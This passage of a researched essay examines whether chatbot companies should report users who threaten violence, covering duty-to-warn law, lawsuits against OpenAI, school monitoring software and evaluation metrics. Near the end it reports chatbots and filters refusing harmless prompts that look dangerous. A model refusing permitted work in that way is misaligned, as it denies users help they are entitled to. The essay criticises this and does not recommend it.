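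Another difference is that *Tarasoff* measures therapists against the standards of their profession, and people who review chats have no comparable profession. But companies can hire people who can judge threats. In *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, Yahoo's chief information security officer, Sean Zadig, says that he and others on his team have worked in law enforcement. To judge a threat, they look at where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he seems able to carry it out. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. That would require less skill from company staff but would send many more reports to the police.

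A therapist hears a threat in person, but a company can store a message for months without anyone reading it. An automated flag tells the company more than an unread message does, but less than a therapist would know. OpenAI has an internal channel called AutoInvestigator that alerts its investigators to worrying activity, but an alert doesn't establish that a user is dangerous, since most flagged users are probably harmless. A lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, discussed by Lior, alleges that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it. Repeated flags are a good reason for someone to review an account, but they don't show that anyone did. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees had read the messages and debated calling the police, so their knowledge was much closer to a therapist's.

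The company has less control over the user than a therapist does. It can refuse requests or close an account, but it can't arrange treatment or start the process of committing someone to hospital. This difference matters less than it seems, because Poddar's doctors couldn't hold him either once the police had let him go. They could still have warned Tarasoff, and a company can also give a warning by phone if it knows whom to call.

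Scale is the biggest practical difference. A therapist sees dozens of patients and might face this decision a few times in a career. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users when the New York Times article appeared, and a company that size could face the decision thousands of times a year. The words "should have determined" would be particularly hard to apply, because after any attack, lawyers could use hindsight to search years of the attacker's chats for signs that the company ought to have noticed.

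### A narrow duty triggered by human review

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a duty that addresses some of these differences. It would apply only after an automated system had flagged a user's behaviour and a person had reviewed it, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. The company would be liable only for its response to alarming messages that its staff had read.

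In the longer analysis, published by Lawfare, Lior gives two main reasons for this approach. First, a court would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain how the model produced a reply. It would instead ask whether the company had enough warning that it should have acted, which is a familiar question in negligence cases. Second, a chatbot company owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes patients, so reporting a user would be less of a breach. The company could respond by restricting the account, alerting the authorities or notifying an emergency contact.

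One objection to the proposal is that if the duty begins when an employee reads a conversation, a company's safest legal strategy is to have employees read fewer of them. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, and they probably would if a company stopped monitoring altogether. But a company could instead raise the score at which a chat goes to a reviewer and say it was protecting privacy. A court would find that much harder to condemn, because the company might be telling the truth about its reason.

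Lawmakers could require companies to search for threats, but that creates a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not searches that private companies choose to make. Zadig warns that a court might treat a company forced to do law enforcement's work as a government agent, which could make its investigations unreasonable searches. Federal law on child sexual abuse material reduces this risk by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. Lior's proposal is similar, which makes it less open to constitutional challenge, but companies would still have an incentive not to look.

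False alarms are another problem. Marple wants companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may be linked to a crime. American financial institutions file millions of these a year. If chatbot companies filed a comparable number, the few reports that mattered would be hard to find. In The Star, Mike German, a former FBI agent, doubts that police can do much with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". Even for therapists, it isn't clear that a mandatory duty saves lives, since one study linked such duties to higher homicide rates.

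Many dangerous users never identify a victim. Poddar identified Tarasoff, but when someone writes about shooting people in general, the company has no particular person to warn. Lior leaves it to the courts to decide how specific a threat must be and who should be told. The police are the obvious people to tell about threats to the public, although a duty owed to everyone in a town would go well beyond what *Tarasoff* established.

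Lior's duty is a sensible minimum when staff have read a serious threat. It would work better if lawmakers also protected companies from liability for any careful decision about whether to report. Otherwise a company might report every user its staff had reviewed, just to avoid liability. A legal duty to report hints would be hard to justify, because the evidence is usually too weak and the chatbot can still ask the user what he means.

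### What existing statutes allow or demand

Several laws already bear on these decisions, but only one of them clearly uses the language of a duty to report threats to life.

| Law | What it does | Does it cover harm to others? |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Lets a provider disclose messages to the government in an emergency | Yes, but it doesn't require disclosure |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service |
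| California's SB 243 | Requires safeguards against suicide and self-harm on companion chatbots | No |
| Canada's federal privacy act | Lets an organisation disclose personal information in an emergency | Yes, but it doesn't require disclosure |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communications providers from disclosing the content of users' messages. However, a provider may give relevant messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A credible threat to shoot someone tonight would qualify. The manager's case would not, and a risk that had been building slowly for six months might not either.

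This exception covers disclosure to the government, not to the person in danger, so a company that wanted to show the manager what his employee had written would need another legal basis. The company might not need the exception at all if the Act doesn't apply to chatbots. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, so the question remains open for other purposes. Whether or not the Act applies, it would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting what it believed was a real emergency.

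**Article 18** of the Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that haven't happened yet but are likely to. "Suspicion" is a lower bar than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", and the article doesn't mention imminence. Article 18 has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024.

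It is unclear whether Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to chatbots. The article covers only hosting services, which the Act defines as storing information provided by users at their request. ChatGPT fits this definition in that it saves users' messages for them to return to. But people use it mainly to generate replies, and a court could treat the storage as incidental. The case for applying Article 18 is stronger for features that let users publish their own chatbots or share conversations. Regulating ChatGPT's search function as a search engine wouldn't determine whether Article 18 applies, because a search engine isn't necessarily a hosting service. A cautious company would act in Europe as if it had a duty to notify the authorities, at least once its staff had read something that made them suspect a planned attack.

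California's **SB 243**, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law as enacted has no equivalent requirements for users who may hurt someone else, so an operator could comply without having a plan for a user who says he wants to kill his neighbour.

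In **Canada**, officials asked OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge attack why it had not told the police. Federal privacy law would not have prevented a report about an emergency, because it lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The organisation must then tell the user in writing without delay, which could alert a dangerous person to the report. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada similarly allowed lawyers to breach legal privilege where there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group.

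No Canadian online harms law applied when OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025. Parliament had let a bill lapse that January, and its main duties concerned social media services. The changes OpenAI promised the Canadian government in February 2026, such as direct contacts with the police, are voluntary. To make reporting compulsory, Parliament would have to choose a threshold for it. A threshold based on imminence would have the same weakness as the one OpenAI used in 2025.

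### What the lawsuits allege

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death lawsuits (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone. Many of the others concern suicide.

These suits use the phrase "failure to warn," which in product liability usually means that a company didn't tell customers about a danger in its product. *Tarasoff* instead concerns a failure to protect a third party from another person. A plaintiff could win on the product liability theory without establishing that chatbot companies have to call the police about anyone.

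The **Tumbler Ridge** suits raise the *Tarasoff* question most directly. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that represents some of the families, about 12 employees identified "an imminent risk of serious harm" and the company's leaders overruled them. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in its own suit, which Law360 describes in *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The allegation contradicts the company's account of the review, but if the plaintiffs can prove it, OpenAI could hardly argue that it never recognised the danger.

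OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company cited where the witnesses and records are, and the province's interest in its own policing, gun regulation and mental health care. This argument is awkward for a company headquartered in California, especially since the province itself chose to sue there. But if it succeeds, the victims would have to start again in a Canadian court.

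OpenAI also argues that no law required it to tell the police about the attacker's chats. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says the unredacted argument became public on 7 December 2026, weeks after the company filed it. In the filing, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that after a series of safe completions in late 2025, she complained about the new version, said she would use a different AI tool, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

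These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, although a chatbot can refuse 1,800 times and still give dangerous help on other occasions. They help less on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, because a company has many chances to notice that something is wrong when its product refuses one person so many times. OpenAI could reply that an automatic refusal doesn't mean anyone at the company knew about the request, which is reasonable for the first few refusals but less persuasive after hundreds.

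Corley has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. In her order of 3 December, she refused to keep the chat logs entirely secret, but allowed limited redactions and withheld conversations about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The cases may therefore depend as much on what the chatbot wrote as on whom the company failed to contact.

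A widow's suit over the **Florida State University** shooting is closer to the problem of hints. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, which killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. Some of his questions were ordinary on their own, so this defence is stronger than it would be if staff had reviewed the user's messages. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she responds to another defence by arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

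A man named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT was partly to blame. *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* (Kang, 2026) reports that Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's estate in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it overlapped with the state one. Courthouse News reports that he refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve all the issues. His ruling doesn't establish that OpenAI owed Adams anything.

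The stalking case in San Francisco comes closest to meeting the condition of an identifiable victim. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated her former boyfriend's account and that employees then restored it. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. The judge issued this urgent order to protect her while the case continued, and did not find that OpenAI should have warned her earlier. The order shows that a court can quickly get information to a potential victim if she already knows enough to ask for it.

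A newer suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" for killing him. Like the Soelberg cases, it is mainly about what the chatbot allegedly did to the user, so the plaintiffs may not need to show that the company had a therapist's duty in order to win.

As of 8 December 2026, no reported ruling in these cases had decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty to the victims of its users. A decision on OpenAI's motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases could be the first to do so. But Corley could leave the question open by sending the cases to Canada or by allowing them to continue because of ChatGPT's own replies.

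### What the prosecutors want

Some prosecutors are asking companies to act without waiting for the courts. On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including the district attorneys of New York City's five boroughs and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle.

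The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to buy a gun without a background check. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a "crisis protocol". People should review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies should refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. The prosecutors also ask companies to publish their firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them.

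The letters have no legal force, but they describe what these prosecutors think a responsible company would do. The requests for human review and for an alternative to the police are reasonable. The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting law enforcement when a user indicates a plan to harm others. OpenAI has criteria for referrals, but it can change or ignore them in a way that it couldn't with a statute.

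The crisis protocol is harder to defend as described. The prosecutors don't want users to be able to undo it by reframing the conversation or calling it role-play. This would stop people who falsely claim to be writing fiction, but it would also leave a real novelist, or a woman asking about a gun because her former husband has threatened her, unable to correct the chatbot's mistake. A better version would have the chatbot withhold dangerous details for the rest of the conversation but let the user's explanation change everything else in the reply.

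## What do monitoring and reporting cost users?

More reporting could make people less safe, although the prosecutors who wrote to the chatbot companies presumably expect it to make them safer. If users expect a company to call the police, some will stop confiding in its chatbot, and the chatbot will have fewer chances to talk them out of violence. The man with the Friday question might leave out his remark that the manager "will regret it". The chatbot would then have only a question about office hours and no reason to ask what he was planning.

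Reporting can backfire in this way only if users know about it and say less because of it. Some of those users must be dangerous people whom the chatbot could have dissuaded, and their silence must lead to more attacks than reports prevent. Of these conditions, there is good evidence only that people say less.

### What people hide when others may find out

*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) asked 789 members of the US National Guard twice whether they were having suicidal thoughts. They knew that only one set of answers could lead to a referral to military mental health staff. When a referral was possible, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% when it was not. Some of this gap may be noise, because 39% of those who reported suicidal thoughts when a referral was possible denied them when it was not. The researchers also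 didn't vary the order of the questions.

Young people in therapy give similar reasons for keeping quiet. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of participants said they hid suicidal thoughts from a mental health professional because they doubted the professional would keep them confidential, which was the most common reason given. One student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was reluctant to be honest with a university counsellor because they came from another state and weren't sure what the local reporting laws were.

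Fear of being reported is only one reason people withhold sensitive information. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two large groups about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Of those who had hidden one of these from a clinician, about seven in ten said they were embarrassed, and more than half said they didn't want to be judged or lectured. People may expect less judgement from a chatbot, which could be why some tell it things they would tell nobody else. A reporting policy would reduce that advantage.

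These studies concern people who were suicidal or had suffered harm. The closest evidence about people who may harm others comes from a clinic for sexual disorders at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland. In the ten years before 1989, 73 men unknown to the police sought help there for possible child sexual abuse. Maryland then began requiring psychiatrists to report abuse that adult patients disclosed at their first assessment, and the clinic had to tell patients about this rule. Self-referrals fell to nearly zero, according to *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (Psychiatric Times, 2014), by the Johns Hopkins psychiatrist Fred Berlin. Berlin also told the Los Angeles Times, in *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*, that the laws reduced the number of abused children identified.

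The fall from 73 to almost none is hard to dismiss, even though it comes from one clinic with no comparison group. Berlin's figures don't show whether more children suffered abuse as a result. The Maryland patients were also confessing to possible crimes, whereas a chatbot user who hints at future violence has usually committed no crime yet and has less to fear from a report. Reporting would therefore probably silence a smaller share of such users.

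Reporting may keep dangerous users from confiding in a chatbot, but that leads to more deaths only if talking to it would have helped. Suppose 100 dangerous users would confide in a chatbot that never reported anyone, and it would dissuade 10 of them. If reporting made 20 of the 100 keep quiet, the chatbot would dissuade only eight of the remaining 80. Reports would have to stop two of the other 72 to make up the difference. If the chatbot would have dissuaded only one user in 100, a single successful report would more than make up for the loss. Most chatbots seldom discouraged violence in tests, so the loss may be small for now, but it will grow if developers train chatbots to respond better.

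### Homicide rates after duty-to-warn laws

In the decades after the *Tarasoff* ruling, American states adopted a therapist's duty to warn at different times, and some never did. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to estimate how the laws affected homicide rates. He found that a mandatory duty raised the rate by 5%, or 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people.

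An earlier version of the study, in the dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), gives the details. Edwards took homicide counts for 1981 to 2003 from death certificates and fitted a model of this form:

ln(homicide rate) = a × mandatory duty + b × optional disclosure + controls + state effects + year effects

"Mandatory duty" is 1 in the years when a state required therapists to warn and 0 otherwise, and "optional disclosure" works the same way for laws that allowed a warning but didn't require one. The state effects remove lasting differences between states, and the year effects remove nationwide changes from year to year. The controls include unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and measures of cocaine use. After these adjustments, a is roughly the proportional change in homicides after a state adopted a mandatory duty.

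Edwards estimated a at 0.058 with a standard error of 0.030. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to a 12% increase, so the main result is borderline significant. The evidence is stronger if the law is counted only from its first full year, which gives an estimate of 0.045 with a standard error of 0.019. Homicides by someone the victim knew rose more, by about 10% to 13%. That fits the theory, because therapists have to warn only about victims they can identify. Car theft, larceny and robbery showed no consistent change, which makes a general crime wave a less likely explanation.

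The study still leaves a lot of doubt. Edwards had no data on whether patients avoided therapy or hid violent thoughts, so the explanation for the increase is untested. The increase is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share is similar, the extra homicides would equal half of all homicides committed by people in that group. Edwards thinks the size is plausible, partly because the laws may have kept other people out of treatment altogether.

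It is also unclear how patients could have reacted so strongly to rules that many therapists misunderstood. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) describes a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. It also notes that another review counted 27 states with a mandatory duty, while Edwards counted 33. This disagreement may not matter much, because it mostly concerns states whose courts had only signalled that they would impose a duty, and Edwards found no increase in those states. Timing is a more serious problem, because many states adopted their laws between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up killings much more in some places than in others. Edwards tried to control for this but acknowledges that good measures of crack use are scarce.

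Laws that only allowed therapists to warn had an estimated effect close to zero, although the data are consistent with anything from a 10% fall to an 11% rise. Chatbot companies in the United States are in much the same position as those therapists, since they may report a user but generally don't have to. The study is therefore a reason to be wary of making reporting compulsory, but it provides little evidence about voluntary referrals.

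### Software that scans pupils' messages

American schools have already tried something similar to what chatbot companies are doing. About 1,500 school districts use software from Gaggle to scan what some six million pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices. An algorithm looks for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying and sends a screenshot to human reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. The Associated Press investigated the results in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation with the *Seattle Times*, and in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

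| District | What the software flagged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 incidents in 10 months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 alerts in four years | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district | One counsellor said the district called parents immediately in about half of cases |

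More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. One former pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". A third of the alerts were accurate, a far higher share than in the earlier chatbot example. This is mainly because Gaggle also scans for common problems such as bullying and depression.

Some false alarms ended in arrest. In Tennessee in August 2023, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment".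 But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, so the school had little freedom to handle it that way.

In another case, a girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

There is little evidence that the software prevents attacks. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but they don't say how many of the pupils involved would have acted. Staff at a Florida school removed two pupils about five minutes after the pair typed a threat about a teacher, and nobody can know what the pupils would otherwise have done. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such software reduces violence. They also cite a 2023 review by the RAND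 research institute that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

Pupils change their behaviour when they know they are being monitored. A counsellor in Vancouver said the school's alerts were good at catching self-harm, but that students found ways around them once they knew about them. A teenager in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. But a pupil near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing that staff would read them. Some chatbot users who hint at violence may also want somebody to notice. They are more likely to get help from a school, where an adult can find them the same day, than from a company that knows only their email address.

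Monitoring also uses money that schools could spend on staff. Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND review, doubts that more alerts would prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors to respond. The same doubt applies to a chatbot company that flags more users than its staff or the local police can properly assess.

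### What a wrong referral does

The worst outcome is that police kill someone who posed no danger to others. Officers who expect a gunman may mistake a person who is confused, frightened or slow to obey for a threat. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai collected reactions to OpenAI's policy, and many readers feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai notes that earlier in 2025, police killed a man during a psychotic episode linked to his use of AI. Someone could also use the system for swatting, which means threatening violence in another person's name so that police raid that person's home.

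A referral can also lead to forced treatment. Polk County had roughly one involuntary hospitalisation for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. A new mother with harm-themed OCD could suffer in the same way if a reviewer mistook her intrusive thoughts for a plan.

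A record can follow someone after the suspicion that led to it has passed. New York expanded its reporting rules for mental health professionals after a mass shooting, and MDedge, a medical news site, reports that about 75,000 people ended up in a database as a result. The governor said this had kept guns away from dangerous people, but the total doesn't show how many of the 75,000 were dangerous. People who fear being entered in such a database also have a reason to avoid treatment. A police report about the man with the Friday question could cause him trouble long after he had resigned and found another job.

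Losing an account is less serious but will happen to more people. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the pupils' online storage. The pupils could show this was a mistake only because some had kept copies. A chatbot user who loses an account may also lose months of work and the conversation needed to prove their innocence.

These harms affect some users more than others. About one pupil in four at Vancouver's arts school triggered an alert, compared with one in ten across the district. One of the arts pupils had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Some of the difference may reflect real distress, but people who write fiction or poetry also write more that a detector can misread. Even an accurate alert can hurt the pupil it was meant to help if it reveals that they are gay or transgender. The Vancouver screenshots may have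 revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six pupils to school officials, and in Durham, North Carolina, an advocate said that an alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. Detectors also make more errors in some languages and dialects than in others. A police visit is likely to be riskier for a user with psychosis, a criminal record or insecure immigration status.

### How users reacted to OpenAI's disclosure

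In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might refer threats against others to the police, in the middle of a long post about mental health. Most of the reactions Al-Sibai collected were hostile. The novelist John Darnielle was sarcastic about involving the police. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, thought it reasonable to suspect that OpenAI was passing "interesting" conversations to the government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers, who often write about crimes when preparing a defence. Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer, called the policy a predictable response to lawsuits that blamed OpenAI for what unwell users had done.

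Al-Sibai suggests that the policy contradicts a recent call by OpenAI's chief executive for chatbot users to have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. The conflict is smaller than Al-Sibai suggests, because therapists may also report a dangerous client. But therapists normally explain the exceptions to confidentiality at the first session, while OpenAI put its exceptions where few users would find them.

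Angry posts are a poor guide to what hundreds of millions of users think, because people who don't mind a policy rarely write about it. Opinion may also depend on which mistake was in the news most recently. Six months later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people were angry that OpenAI had failed to call the police.

No published survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether people tell chatbots less once they know that companies may report them to the police. More than a year after the disclosure, people were still typing open threats to chatbots, which suggests that many users don't know about reporting or don't think about it. But this evidence comes only from people who kept talking, and companies can't count those who went quiet or moved to a chatbot that doesn't report. OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge attacker largely stopped using ChatGPT once its answers became more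 cautious. This suggests that users can easily leave, although her complaint wasn't about reporting.

### Measures that could preserve trust

A company that has to report some users can still limit how much trust it loses, and the best-supported way is to give clear notice. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), the trial in which teenagers listened to a recorded medical visit, also included a group who heard nothing about confidentiality. Only 53% of them would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions. Chance could explain part of this gap, but the result suggests that an honest, limited promise doesn't lose more trust than silence does. Without clear notice, users can be promised privacy they don't have, as happened in Durham's schools. While the district was testing Gaggle,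 a teacher promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and the software then alerted school officials to what the pupil had written. The school board dropped the software in 2023.

Companies can also notify users just before reporting them. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists said that warnings had helped the relationship or made no difference when the therapists had discussed them with the patient beforehand, but had damaged it when there was no discussion. *The Duty to Warn/Protect* (1987) concludes that a warning can have good therapeutic results, especially if the patient takes part. A chatbot company could talk to a user before alerting their trusted contact, but this would be reckless if the user had a gun and was on his way to his manager's house.

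Trust also depends on what the company looks for. Once psychiatrists in Maryland had to report abuse that patients admitted committing, such patients stayed away. But Berlin writes that some people who had viewed illegal images did seek treatment, because psychiatrists didn't have to report that. A chatbot company should promise to refer users only over serious violence, not over drug use, immigration status or past offences that pose no current danger. Critics of OpenAI fear that monitoring will expand under pressure from governments and the public. A written limit wouldn't prevent that, but it would make any expansion visible.

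Keeping records only briefly limits the damage if something leaks. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for records about Gaggle, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 pupils' documents. The documents included names and weren't password-protected. Gaggle has since restricted access to the screenshots after 72 hours. But if a company deletes everything quickly, it can't notice a grievance that builds over months, and a user who appeals may find the evidence gone. A reasonable compromise would be to delete flags soon after a reviewer dismisses them, and to keep records longer only when the company has banned or referred someone.

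An appeal can restore an account, but it comes too late for someone the police have already arrested. If a company learns that it reported a harmless person to the police, it should also tell them it was wrong and ask them to correct their records.

Published counts and outside audits let people check whether a company keeps its promises. The Associated Press could calculate Lawrence's false alarm rate only because schools have to answer public records requests, which chatbot companies don't. Officials in the Oklahoma district said they didn't measure how well the software worked but believed it had saved lives. An auditor could test such a belief by examining a sample of flags, including those that staff dismissed, and could check whether errors affect some groups more than others. But more strangers would then read private conversations, so the sample should be small and the names removed.

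A narrow purpose is probably the most important of these measures, because it means fewer people have anything to fear and the notice can be short enough for users to understand.

### What potential victims are owed

The costs discussed so far fall on the user, who at least chose to use the chatbot. The manager accepted no terms of service and doesn't know the conversation exists, so he can't agree to bear the risk that his employee is serious. Johnson and colleagues argue that an identifiable victim has a moral right to avoid preventable death or serious injury, and that this gives the victim a claim on a therapist who knows of the patient's violent intentions and can try to prevent the harm. Staff who have read a credible threat are in a similar position, even if their relationship with the user is much weaker.

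This is a good reply to anyone who treats reporting purely as a question of users' privacy, but a weaker one to the argument that reporting backfires, because future victims also have an interest in dangerous people continuing to talk. If Edwards is right, mandatory duties meant to protect victims created more victims. Potential victims have a claim to protection, and a report is only one way to provide it. Under California law, for example, a therapist who thinks a warning might increase the danger can protect the victim by other means, according to *No duty to warn in California* (2014).

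Reporting doesn't always protect people, either. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* describes interviews with 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued warnings. In almost half of the cases, they couldn't reach the intended victim.

Reporting is easier to justify when a threat is specific and credible. The user has already confided, so staying silent would preserve only other users' trust, while a report could save a particular person's life. Few users would expect a company to keep quiet about a man who has bought a gun and named his victim, so the company should lose little trust by acting. A policy of reporting hints, however, would frighten many harmless people into silence. It would also do very little to protect the manager, because users would stop telling the chatbot that their manager "will regret it".

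## How should responses be evaluated for both safety and trust?

A reply that might stop an attack can also drive away an innocent user, so an evaluation has to measure both effects. Few published tests do, since some count how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests and others count how often it refuses harmless ones, usually with unrelated sets of questions.

### Why a refusal rate is a poor measure

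The refusal rate is the share of requests that a chatbot declines. In the manager's case, a safety test based on this rate would score "I can't help with that" above asking the man whether he is thinking about hurting his manager, because the question is neither a refusal nor an answer. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had graders label such questions "clarify" but then counted them with refusals as failures to comply. That made sense for a study of compliance, but a safety test that did the same would give the question and the flat refusal the same score.

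*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm, and had a range of models write the next reply. Only 5.4% of the replies were refusals. The models differed far more in how often they discouraged self-harm or violence. GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2% of the relevant replies, and Qwen3.5-9B in 5.0%.

A single refusal rate also doesn't show which part of a system is refusing. Jordan tested Anthropic's Opus 5 on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. A separate filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model could have prevented only about a quarter of these refusals. Software that looks for refusal phrases can also miscount refusals. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% across all of Jordan's prompts, while model graders that assessed the whole reply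 put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal and then answered.

### Six quantities to score

A better test scores several qualities of a reply separately.

| Quantity | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The chatbot responds to the cue, for example by asking what the user meant |
| Withholding | It leaves out anything that would make an attack easier |
| Discouragement | It tries to dissuade a user who may be considering violence |
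| Fitting help | It suggests a person or service suited to the user's problem |
| Usefulness | A harmless user gets what they came for, immediately or after a short explanation |
| Willingness | The user would continue the conversation or seek help elsewhere |

Averaging safety and trust scores would be a mistake, because a chatbot could then make up for helping an attacker by being pleasant to everyone else. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, scores safety and helpfulness separately. It also gives a failing safety score to chatbots that rely only on generic warnings or uninformative refusals.

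The closest existing model for the first four scores is VERA-MH, a scoring guide for conversations about suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes its separate scores for noticing a possible risk and for asking about it. In half of the paper's 90 simulated conversations, a model grader found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. According to Spring Health's *Advancing safer AI standards for children and mental health*, the current version of VERA-MH covers only adults at risk of suicide, so somebody would have to write an equivalent for harm to others. VERA-MH also treats a false alarm as a minor fault. That may be reasonable for an unnecessary question about suicide, but wrongly suspecting someone of violence can do more harm.

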